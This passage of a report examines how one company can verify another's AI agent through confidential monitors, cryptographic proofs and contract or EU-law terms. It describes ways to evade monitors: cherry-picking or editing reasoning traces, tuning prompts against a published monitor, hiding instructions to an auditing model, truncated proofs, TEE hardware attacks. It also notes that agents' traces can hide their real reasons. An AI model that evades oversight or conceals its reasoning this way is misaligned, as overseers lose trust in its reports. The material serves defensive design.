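
The secret key never leaves the hardware, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. If B changed one line of the program, the hash would change. The random number stops B from presenting an old attestation as a new one.

A check on the boxes recommendation could work like this:

1. A and B agree on a monitor program and write down its hash. The program asks whether B's agent treated a payment to B as a reason to choose the supplier.
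2. A cloud company starts the monitor in a TEE. A and B each check the attestation against the agreed hash.
3. B encrypts the raw trace so that only the TEE can read it, and sends it in with the recommendation.
4. The monitor reads the trace and answers "clear" or "flag".
5. The TEE signs the verdict together with hashes of the monitor, the trace and the recommendation. It then erases the trace.
6. A's agent places the order only if the signature is valid and the verdict is "clear".

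After a flag, A can hold the order and ask for an audit without having seen B's supplier list, its prompt or the size of any commission. The TEE keeps nothing, so it creates no archive of traces that someone could steal and train a model on. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, suggested using a capable model in this role, as a trusted third party with restricted inputs and outputs and no memory between cases.

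### Is it the real trace?

Step 3 is the weakest part of the design because B supplies the trace. The attestation shows which program read the trace but not where the trace came from. B could delete the remark about its commission, or run the agent ten times and submit the cleanest trace. Even if 90% of bad traces contain an incriminating remark, ten runs would give B at least one clean trace 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

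Running the agent inside the TEE too would remedy this. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an open-source program wraps a developer's private agent and passes everything the agent receives and produces through a safety check. The attestation covers the wrapper, so the developer can keep the agent's prompt secret. In the boxes purchase, a similar wrapper could capture the trace as the agent writes it and hold back the recommendation until the monitor has finished.

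*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) adds a stricter link between input and output. Its software records the user's input before the work starts and lets only the authorised operation write the result. It also keeps a flag for each of the four conditions the run must meet, and the evidence counts only if all four are set. This would make it hard for B to attach an honest-looking trace to a recommendation that came from somewhere else.

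This works best if B runs an open model. The agent that Jin and colleagues tested used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API. Their wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine API, but it receives only what the developer chooses to return, which is often a summary or an encrypted block instead of the raw reasoning. To check the raw trace of such an agent, the model's developer, a third company, would have to agree to host the monitor.

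The experiments on monitoring show that a genuine trace can still leave out the real reason for a choice, and secure hardware does not prevent this.

### Choosing a monitor that B cannot practise against

A hash is useful to A only if A knows what the hashed program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a company running secret code in a TEE can prove that something ran correctly, but not that the code deserves trust. It suggests having an auditor inspect the code and tie the findings to the hash.

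The monitor should also be independent of B. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits on independence, and gives grade 0 to a regulator's auditor that runs the audited company's own model on that company's logs. By the same reasoning, a monitor built on the model inside B's agent would be a poor choice.

Publishing the monitor lets everyone inspect it, but it also lets B run a private copy thousands of times and adjust its own prompt until the monitor marks recommendations driven by commission as "clear". Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could do this to their open-source safety check and still present a valid attestation, so they say nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety. The checks also make ordinary mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tried, caught 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false.

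B would find it harder to practise against a secret monitor. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) show how such a monitor could work. A model's owner sends the encrypted model into a TEE, an auditor sends encrypted tests into the same TEE, and neither sees the other's material. The tests run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system, and only an overall result comes out.

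An auditor could supply the box's monitor in the same way. A and B would both inspect the outer program, which would release only the word "clear" or "flag". The monitor inside would stay secret from B. The auditor would first test the monitor on traces with known answers and publish how many bad traces it catches and how many honest ones it flags. B would still learn a little about the monitor each time a recommendation failed, so the auditor should replace it from time to time.

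B could also hide instructions to the monitor in the material it reads. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, accepts that this attack may succeed, because an auditing model has to read the files to judge them. His system makes the owner of the files commit to them before the audit starts and countersign a record of everything the auditor read, so a successful attack leaves signed evidence. This deters a company somewhat if it expects to be sued, but very little otherwise.

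### What repeated verdicts leak

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information about the trace, so 1,000 verdicts reveal at most 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text. The real figure is usually lower, because A learns little from a verdict it expected. If the monitor flags 2% of recommendations, 1,000 verdicts carry about 141 bits on average.

Rowstron's auditor can answer "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. He limits a session to about 40 questions, or 80 bits, so that nobody can extract a 256-bit secret key. But the limit applies to each session separately, and four sessions would allow 320 bits. B would need a limit that covers all of A's sessions, and perhaps also the sessions of companies that might share answers with A.

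Counting bits is also a poor guide to harm, because some valuable secrets are short. Suppose B's commission is between 0% and 10%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points. A could identify it among the 101 possible values with at most seven yes-or-no questions, starting with "Is it above 5%?". A should therefore not be free to make up its own questions.

Even if the TEE answered only one fixed question, A could learn which suppliers pay B from the answers over many orders. B has little basis for objecting to that. If B still refused, the TEE could give one verdict for every 50 recommendations. A would learn much less, but the verdict would come too late to stop most of the orders.

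The time a monitor takes to answer can also reveal information, such as the length of the trace. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes, though he did not build this. That delay is acceptable when ordering a year's supply of boxes but too long for many automated payments.

A monitor's explanations leak far more private information than its verdicts. Duddu and He found that models running in TEEs can still reveal private inputs in their outputs. They trained their models not to repeat such inputs and added a second check that rewrites suspicious outputs. Limiting the monitor to one word avoids most of this work, but A then learns nothing about what went wrong.

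### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks on TEEs, called TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both involve placing a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. They work because current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text. TEE.fail extracts secrets by observing the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same physical memory. Manufacturers can fix the underlying weakness only by changing the encryption engine inside the processor.

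An attacker has to reach the machine to install such a device, so guarded data centres are safer. B should therefore not host the monitor, because it would have physical access and plenty of time on its own premises. If B obtained the key that signs attestations, it could sign "clear" for traces that no monitor had read.

Guarding the building does not stop attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates one on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP server processors, sold as EPYC Milan. The attack extracts the secret from which these processors derive their attestation keys. A should therefore refuse attestations from that generation, whatever software updates they list.

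*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* says that attestation prevents a company from fabricating a record before committing to it, which signatures alone cannot do. But it also says that its scheme offers no protection if an attacker obtains the root key on which the attestations depend.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on TEEs from several manufacturers, which makes a false verdict harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three manufacturers' TEEs has an independent 5% chance of being broken. If A insists on three matching verdicts, a forger has to break all three TEEs, and the chance of that is about 0.01%. But B's trace is now on three machines, and the chance that at least one leaks it is 14%. B may therefore reasonably ask A to accept a verdict from one machine.

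### Systems built so far

Researchers have built several systems that contain parts of this design.

| System | What it ran | Hardware | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Safety tests on Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits | Amazon's TEE, without a graphics processor (GPU) | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU |
| Jin and colleagues | A private agent using GPT-5.1, with an open safety check | Amazon's TEE | 25–38% slower, plus 0.1 seconds for each attestation |
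| Rowstron | An auditing agent using Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 21 code collections | An ordinary computer imitating a TEE | 20–85 minutes per audit |

Schnabl and colleagues say their system costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a factor of about 48. The lower figure includes only the added cost of using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. It leaves out the TEE, which more than doubles the cost. They expect GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

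According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers a language model that runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and it publishes a policy listing the versions of the model and system prompt it has approved.

Rowstron's system comes closest to a confidential monitor for the boxes purchase. He gave it the code behind published research papers, treated the code as private, and asked whether the code did what the paper described. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the answer was always "no". The system also found that he had not yet programmed the limits on questions described in a draft of his own paper.

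It was less consistent on matters of judgement, such as whether the code was of production quality. Eighteen of the 63 answers to the three more subjective questions changed when Rowstron swapped the papers, although the code was the same. That is 29%, though he reports less than 20%. Whether a commission swayed B's agent is also a matter of judgement, so a monitor should probably read each trace several times before answering.

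Rowstron's test provides little evidence about security because the TEE was an imitation and the auditing agent sent parts of the code to Google's model. No test in the table combined an agreed monitor, a vendor's raw reasoning and a real TEE.

### Proving what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof shows a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Unlike a TEE, it doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer's key. Song (2026) objects to TEEs in *FlashProve-Next* because of this dependence and because they tie customers to particular processors.

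To prove what its model wrote, a provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For each reply it then proves a statement that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes as:

y = F(W, x, r)

W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, r is the random seed used to pick words, y is the reply, and F is the model's whole calculation. The provider's software turns the calculation into equations, commits to the intermediate values and answers random checks on them. If any step is wrong, the checks almost certainly fail. The customer can verify the proof without having the weights.

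The equations need whole numbers, but models normally run on rounded decimals, and their results vary slightly with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests. Most proof systems therefore prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, which the provider has to serve to its customers. In Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions.

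The cost of cryptographic proofs has fallen quickly. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) put the cost for the largest models orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU when it processes many requests together.

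| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | What the proof hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 59 seconds for one request of 1,024 tokens, or 221–226 seconds for 24 | 19 MB | The weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | Nothing reliably |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | By design, the weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning |

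Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to figures collected in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). Generating a proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, which would hardly matter for an order on which A might waste $20,000. The details of what each system checks are a bigger obstacle than the price.

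FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a careful comparison of suppliers may run longer. Solberg notes that each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and that a reply that has been cut short still passes the check. A company could therefore submit a reasoning trace that stops just before the remark about the commission. Sable covers the whole reply, including the choice of words and where it ends, but it reveals some of the calculation to whoever checks it. Solberg recommends it for open models and auditors, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

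Song's system is the most relevant to hidden reasoning and the furthest from practical use. It checks the model as it normally runs, but checks only a random sample of the work. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. A 20-token remark about commission would be 1% of a 2,000-token trace, so B's developer could rewrite it without risk. Tightening the limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof and still leave the remark unprotected. Song has also not yet finished proving that the fast version in the table keeps secret data hidden.

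### A valid proof of a bad reason

A perfect proof attached to B's box recommendation would be just as valid if B's prompt had told the model to favour suppliers that pay, because the model would still have correctly calculated its reply from its input. Song explicitly does not cover whether what outside tools report is true. *AI Identity* (2026) likewise says that neither attestation nor audit trails can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate.

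The proof does let A verify which model answered. If B switched models after A's tests, it could not produce proofs that match the original commitment. Moonshot, which passed off Claude's answers as its own model's, could not have produced matching proofs either.

A proof can also establish that a trace is real, which is where the TEE design is weakest. B's developer would prove that the committed model wrote the hidden trace and then the recommendation. A second proof would show that the agreed monitor read the same trace and returned "clear". A would see neither the trace nor the prompt. None of the three systems in the table combines two proofs this way, though FlashProve's speed suggests this may soon be practical.

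*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* argues that the qualities that make an agent trustworthy are too open-ended to write as equations. The second proof avoids this objection because its equations would describe only the monitor's calculation, not honesty itself. But A would then depend entirely on the monitor's judgement. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) argues more generally that zero-knowledge audits shift trust elsewhere but do not remove the need for it.

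### Computing on data that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. For the boxes purchase, A could enter the name of the recommended supplier and B its list of companies that pay commission, and both would learn only whether the name is on the list. This check takes far less computation than running a language model, and it may answer A's most pressing question without a reasoning trace, though B could still leave a name off its list.

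Running a whole monitor this way is much harder. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes that such systems generally need many rounds of messages between the parties and large data transfers.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. B could send A its encrypted trace, and A could run the monitor on it without being able to read it. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes a safety check designed for encrypted models. But the monitor's verdict would also be encrypted, and only B would have the key. A would have to trust B's report of the verdict or demand proof that B had decrypted it correctly.

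Running a full language model under homomorphic encryption is too slow for these checks for now. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts it at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal use, so a one-second check would take about 3 to 28 hours. In a comparison in *CipherGenome* (2026), a standard method took at least 49 seconds to process one token with one part of a model for genetic data.

### Which method can stop an order?

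| Method | What it proves to A | What stays hidden | Who must be trusted | Cost | Fast enough to stop an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in a TEE | That the agreed program gave this verdict on this input | The trace, apart from what verdicts reveal | The chip's manufacturer, the machine's host and whoever tested the monitor | 25–38% more time in one trial, far more without a GPU | Yes, often within seconds |
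| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | That a committed model produced this text | The weights, and in some designs the prompt and reasoning | Whoever wrote and checked the proof software | About 70–95 times the GPU time for FlashProve | Only if the action can wait a minute or more |
| Multi-party computation | The joint result, if the parties follow the rules | Each party's input | The other parties, in many designs | Many rounds of messages and heavy data transfer | For comparing lists, but not for a language-model monitor |
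| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing, without a further proof | The trace | B, to report the verdict truthfully | 10,000–100,000 times slower | No |

For the box purchase, a TEE at a cloud company that neither A nor B controls is the most practical choice today. In the trial by Jin and colleagues, one safety check took about half a second and a fact-checker that searched the web took about 20 seconds, so A can easily hold a year's order until either finishes.

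A should also have an auditor check some of the verdicts later. If B keeps its encrypted traces, the auditor can decrypt a few dozen, confirm that their hashes match the signed ones, and rerun the monitor on them. A signed "clear" on a trace that the monitor repeatedly flags would suggest that someone broke the hardware and forged the verdict.

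## What do laws and contracts require where one company's agent hands work to another's?

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs and human oversight for some uses of AI agents, but it gives customers no general right to read another company's records. Company A therefore has to get most of the access it needs through its contract with company B. EU rules on banks' technology suppliers are a useful model for that contract.

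### Three tiers of governance

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in a system.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | In the boxes purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | A runs the sourcing and credit-check agents itself |
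| Federated governance | Several organisations together, or an intermediary such as a marketplace | The shared rules bind every member | A, B and C accept common terms |
| Open environment | Nobody, though some companies adopt voluntary standards | Each company verifies the other's claims or treats it as untrusted | A's agent finds B's through its public Agent Card |

A company can leave the first tier without noticing. If A thinks it is writing to a supplier's sales staff but an agent composes the replies, A is dealing with an agent it does not govern. However, if B only hosted A's own purchasing agent, Reid and colleagues would count the two companies as jointly running one agent.

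For the federated tier, the report divides the controls between the company that deploys an agent and the shared framework.

| Task | What A can do alone | What needs shared rules or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Log its own agents' actions | Verifiable identities, and a tamper-evident log built from each company's signed records |
| Authorisation | Have a person review large or irreversible purchases | Agreed meanings for terms such as "place order", confirmation before commitment, and a cooling-off period |
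| Oversight | Monitor its own agents | Compulsory incident reporting, and monitoring for patterns across all the agents |
| Evaluation (checking that the system is fit for use) | Test its agent against simulated partners | Compulsory joint tests in a shared environment |

One of the report's examples shows why authorisation needs both columns. A buyer lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises partway through a several-day negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000. The buyer corrects it, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. Another company has already relied on the deal, so the buyer cannot undo it alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again before agreeing, or having a cooling-off period, would have prevented the loss.

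For oversight, Reid and colleagues prefer monitoring that looks for patterns across many companies, rather than asking companies to open their agents to full inspection by their partners. This protects secrets, and it might reveal that B's agent recommends the same expensive supplier to most of its customers. But A's buyer would not learn from it why the agent recommended that supplier for this order.

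They also warn that a company can give away secrets by refusing to answer. If B answered every question except those about suppliers that pay it commission, A could soon work out which suppliers those were. B should therefore agree in advance which kinds of question it will answer, and apply the same rule to every supplier.

The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves legal doctrine to others. Many of its controls need someone to write and enforce common rules. A marketplace operator could do that, but A, B and C have no such operator, so their contracts have to set the rules and provide for enforcement.

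### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and left duties that already applied in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives these dates:

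| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models, and confidentiality duties | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including those on transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The duties on logging, human oversight and suppliers' information belong to the high-risk rules, so none of them applies yet. The transparency rules do apply, so if B's agent telephoned a supplier's sales staff, the staff would generally have to be told that they were talking to an AI system. But these rules do not entitle A to an explanation of B's recommendation.

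By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. B therefore has no finished EU standard specifying what an adequate log contains.

Even after 2027, the high-risk rules will probably not cover the purchase of the boxes. Annex III covers uses such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not buying packaging or checking a company's finances. If the rival supplier were a sole trader, C's agent would be assessing a person, so its credit check might fall under Annex III. General law on agency or bribery might also cover B's undisclosed commission, depending on the country and on whether B legally acts for A or just sells it a service.

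### The same chain, used for hiring

Suppose the three companies use a similar chain to hire warehouse staff. A uses B's agent to shortlist applicants, and B's agent asks C's to score their qualifications. Under the Act, this is a high-risk use. The company that offers such a system under its own name is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) would divide the duties roughly as follows.

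| Company | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under A's control for at least six months |
| B | Provider | Build in automatic logging and human oversight, explain how to interpret the output, keep the logs under B's control for at least six months, and give authorities access to them on a reasoned request |
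| C | B's supplier, and perhaps a provider too | Agree in writing with B on the information, technical access and help that B needs to comply |

The phrase "under their control" is crucial because A controls the log of its request and B's reply, but B holds the log of how its agent compared the applicants. The Act lets an authority ask B for that log but gives A no matching right. B's instructions must describe any mechanism that lets A collect logs, but only "where relevant".

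The logs may also leave out information an overseer needs. The Act requires a system to be able to record events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor its operation, but it does not mention reasoning traces or delegation IDs. It lists specific minimum entries only for certain biometric systems, so B could probably comply by logging what its agent did but not why.

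The human oversight rules are harder to meet. A's staff must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it and stop the system safely. A can easily ignore B's shortlist, but stopping the work is more difficult because cancelling an A2A task does not necessarily stop the work B has passed to C. B would probably have to build a stop procedure that reaches C's agent.

The Act will also give a rejected applicant the right to have A explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it, if the decision was based on a high-risk system and significantly affects the applicant. A cannot explain why B's agent ranked the applicant low unless B supplies the reasons. A therefore has good grounds to demand those reasons in its contract with B, even though the applicant's right is only against A.

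### Is a remote agent a component or a separate system?

The duty to make a written agreement covers anyone who supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for use in a high-risk system. C's agent could therefore be both an AI system in its own right and part of what B's system uses. C cannot avoid the duty just by running the agent on its own computers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support the same conclusion. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft's approach extends to connected agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. Splitting the shortlisting among several agents would therefore not take it outside the rules. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, note that the guidelines are not strictly binding, though they will influence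 regulators. The guidelines also address which systems are high-risk, not who is the provider of a chain that three companies assembled.

A could become the provider. Suppose B sells a general sourcing agent meant for finding suppliers, and A uses it to find staff. A would take on the provider's duties because it changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one. The law blog Data Protection Report (2026) warns that a company can also take on these duties by creating an agent, even if it did none of the original development.

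B would then normally have to give A technical documentation, information about known limitations and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if B has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in B's terms could therefore leave A with a provider's duties but without that help. The separate requirement for a written agreement with suppliers would still apply, so A should not use B's agent for hiring until it has one.

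That requirement is hard to meet when agents choose partners at run time. If an agent finds an unknown company's Agent Card and sends that company an applicant's details, the two companies have no signed agreement on technical access. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's first task is to make an exhaustive inventory of its agent's external actions. It concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. B could list "send qualifications to C" in its inventory, but not every company its agent might discover next year. For high-risk work, B should allow only partners that have already signed an agreement.

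### Trade secrets under the Act

The Act protects secrets mainly by controlling who receives them. Authorities that obtain B's logs must keep them confidential under an article that has applied since August 2025.

The protection is less clear between B and its supplier C. Osborne Clarke's text protects trade secrets when an original provider has to help a new one, but that paragraph doesn't mention the written agreements with suppliers. However, the Act's preamble says that suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets, and ordinary trade secret law still applies. So the omission probably doesn't oblige C to hand over its scoring method, but B and C should settle this in their contract. For example, C could show the method to an auditor and give B only the test results.

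The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and some of their suppliers. These terms would be a good starting point even for purchases outside the high-risk rules, where A cannot get B's logs through a regulator.

### What banks already require of their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It deals with a similar problem, because a bank remains responsible for its services even when another company's computers run them.

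If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the bank's contract to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator can all use these rights, and the supplier must cooperate. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. In B's case, an auditor might see another customer's prices in redacted form.

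Another EU regulation, from 2025, extends these terms to subcontractors. The bank's contract must state which services the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The subcontractor must grant the bank and its regulator the same access, inspection and audit rights. The supplier must also notify the bank of material changes to its subcontracting early enough for the bank to object.

If A, B and C followed this pattern, A's contract would require B to get C's consent to an audit before C received any work. A would not need its own contract with C. DORA does not apply to A, a retailer, but it is strong evidence that technology companies can accept such terms when their customers are required to demand them.

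The pattern works less well for partners that an agent chooses while running. A bank assesses a supplier and signs a contract before it relies on the service, whereas B's agent might find a credit checker and use it within seconds. One solution is a list of approved companies. B's agent could still choose among five credit checkers for each order, as long as all five had signed contracts beforehand.

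Agents also change faster than subcontracting arrangements do. A bank may have weeks to consider a new subcontractor, but B might change its agent's prompt several times a day. Notice of every edit would be useless to A, so B should report a new model or a change in how its agent weighs suppliers, and log the rest.

An audit right against B also cannot recover reasoning that B's model developer withholds. Regulators enforce DORA, whereas a retailer ordering boxes may have to accept B's standard terms or go elsewhere.

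### Official work outside the EU

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, keep people accountable for them, and agree with outside suppliers on who is responsible for what. A company can cite the framework when asking a supplier for contract terms, but the supplier can refuse.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations should identify AI agents, delegate access to them and log their actions. The paper focuses on agents that companies use in their own operations, and it proposes a project but sets no rules. Even basic arrangements between companies are unsettled. Reid and colleagues find that no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making different vendors' identity systems work together.

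The White House accord of September 2026 does not fill this gap either. Reuters (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary and apply to those six companies. They might cover the developer of the model inside B's agent, but they would not give A or its auditor access to B's records of the boxes order.

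An industry group, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, is working more directly on delegation chains. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci and Lu, recommends that the conditions on a delegation travel with it from one company to the next. It also recommends that companies design their systems so that investigators can reconstruct the chain, and that they refuse any action if they cannot verify the authority for it. Because a customer may withdraw authority just as an agent is using it, the report says companies should decide beforehand whether the action may finish and how to record it.

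Bucci and Lu's report is an early draft and is not binding. It treats a system that only gives advice as influencing a decision without exercising authority, a distinction that would not help A much. B's agent only recommends a supplier, but its advice could cost A $20,000. A's contract should therefore cover recommendations as well as purchases.

### Five terms for A's contract with B

In plain words, A needs B to agree to the following:

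1. For every order, B will keep its agent's instructions, the model's name and version, every tool call and result, every message to another company, and any reasoning that B receives. B will keep these records until a year after the last delivery, and will send A a fingerprint of them with each recommendation.
2. With each recommendation, B will state which facts decided it, what would have changed it, and what B earns from any of the suppliers it considered. B will not instruct or train its agent to leave these facts out of its reasoning.
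3. B's agent will pass A's work only to companies that have already accepted equivalent terms. B will give their names to the auditor, and will answer to A for their work as if it were B's own.
4. An auditor approved by both companies may inspect a random sample of A's orders, and any order that A disputes, at B and at the companies B uses. The auditor will tell A whether B kept to these terms, but will not pass on B's methods, supplier lists or other customers' data.
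5. B will tell A before it changes the model or the way its agent weighs suppliers, and within a day of finding a fault that may have affected A's orders. If B breaks these terms or cannot produce a record, it will repay the difference between the recommended supplier's price and the lowest suitable quote.

The first term requires much longer storage than the AI Act's six-month minimum, which would end when the supplier had delivered only half of the boxes. The fifth term removes a reason to delete records, because B would owe A the same $20,000 for a missing record as for a biased recommendation.

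The third term lets B hide C's name from A, which is reasonable for a credit check on a company. That term would not be enough in the hiring example because, under EU data protection law, if B handles applicants' data on A's behalf, it needs A's authorisation before bringing in another company to process it. A would have to know about C, though it still would not need C's scoring method.

B cannot promise records that only its model developer holds. Some developers delete their copies after 30 days, so B should at least promise to ask the developer to keep them as soon as A disputes an order. A would need to raise the dispute before the records are deleted, so it should review its largest orders within the first few weeks.

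B is most likely to resist the fourth and fifth terms, and A may not give B enough business to insist on them. A marketplace could impose the same terms on all its members, so that A would not have to negotiate with each vendor and many customers could share the cost of an auditor.

If A's agent deals with a vendor that has signed no agreement, A can still limit its risk. Reid and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's goals and available actions in open environments. For example, A could let its agent collect quotes from such vendors but not send them confidential data, and require a person to approve any order.
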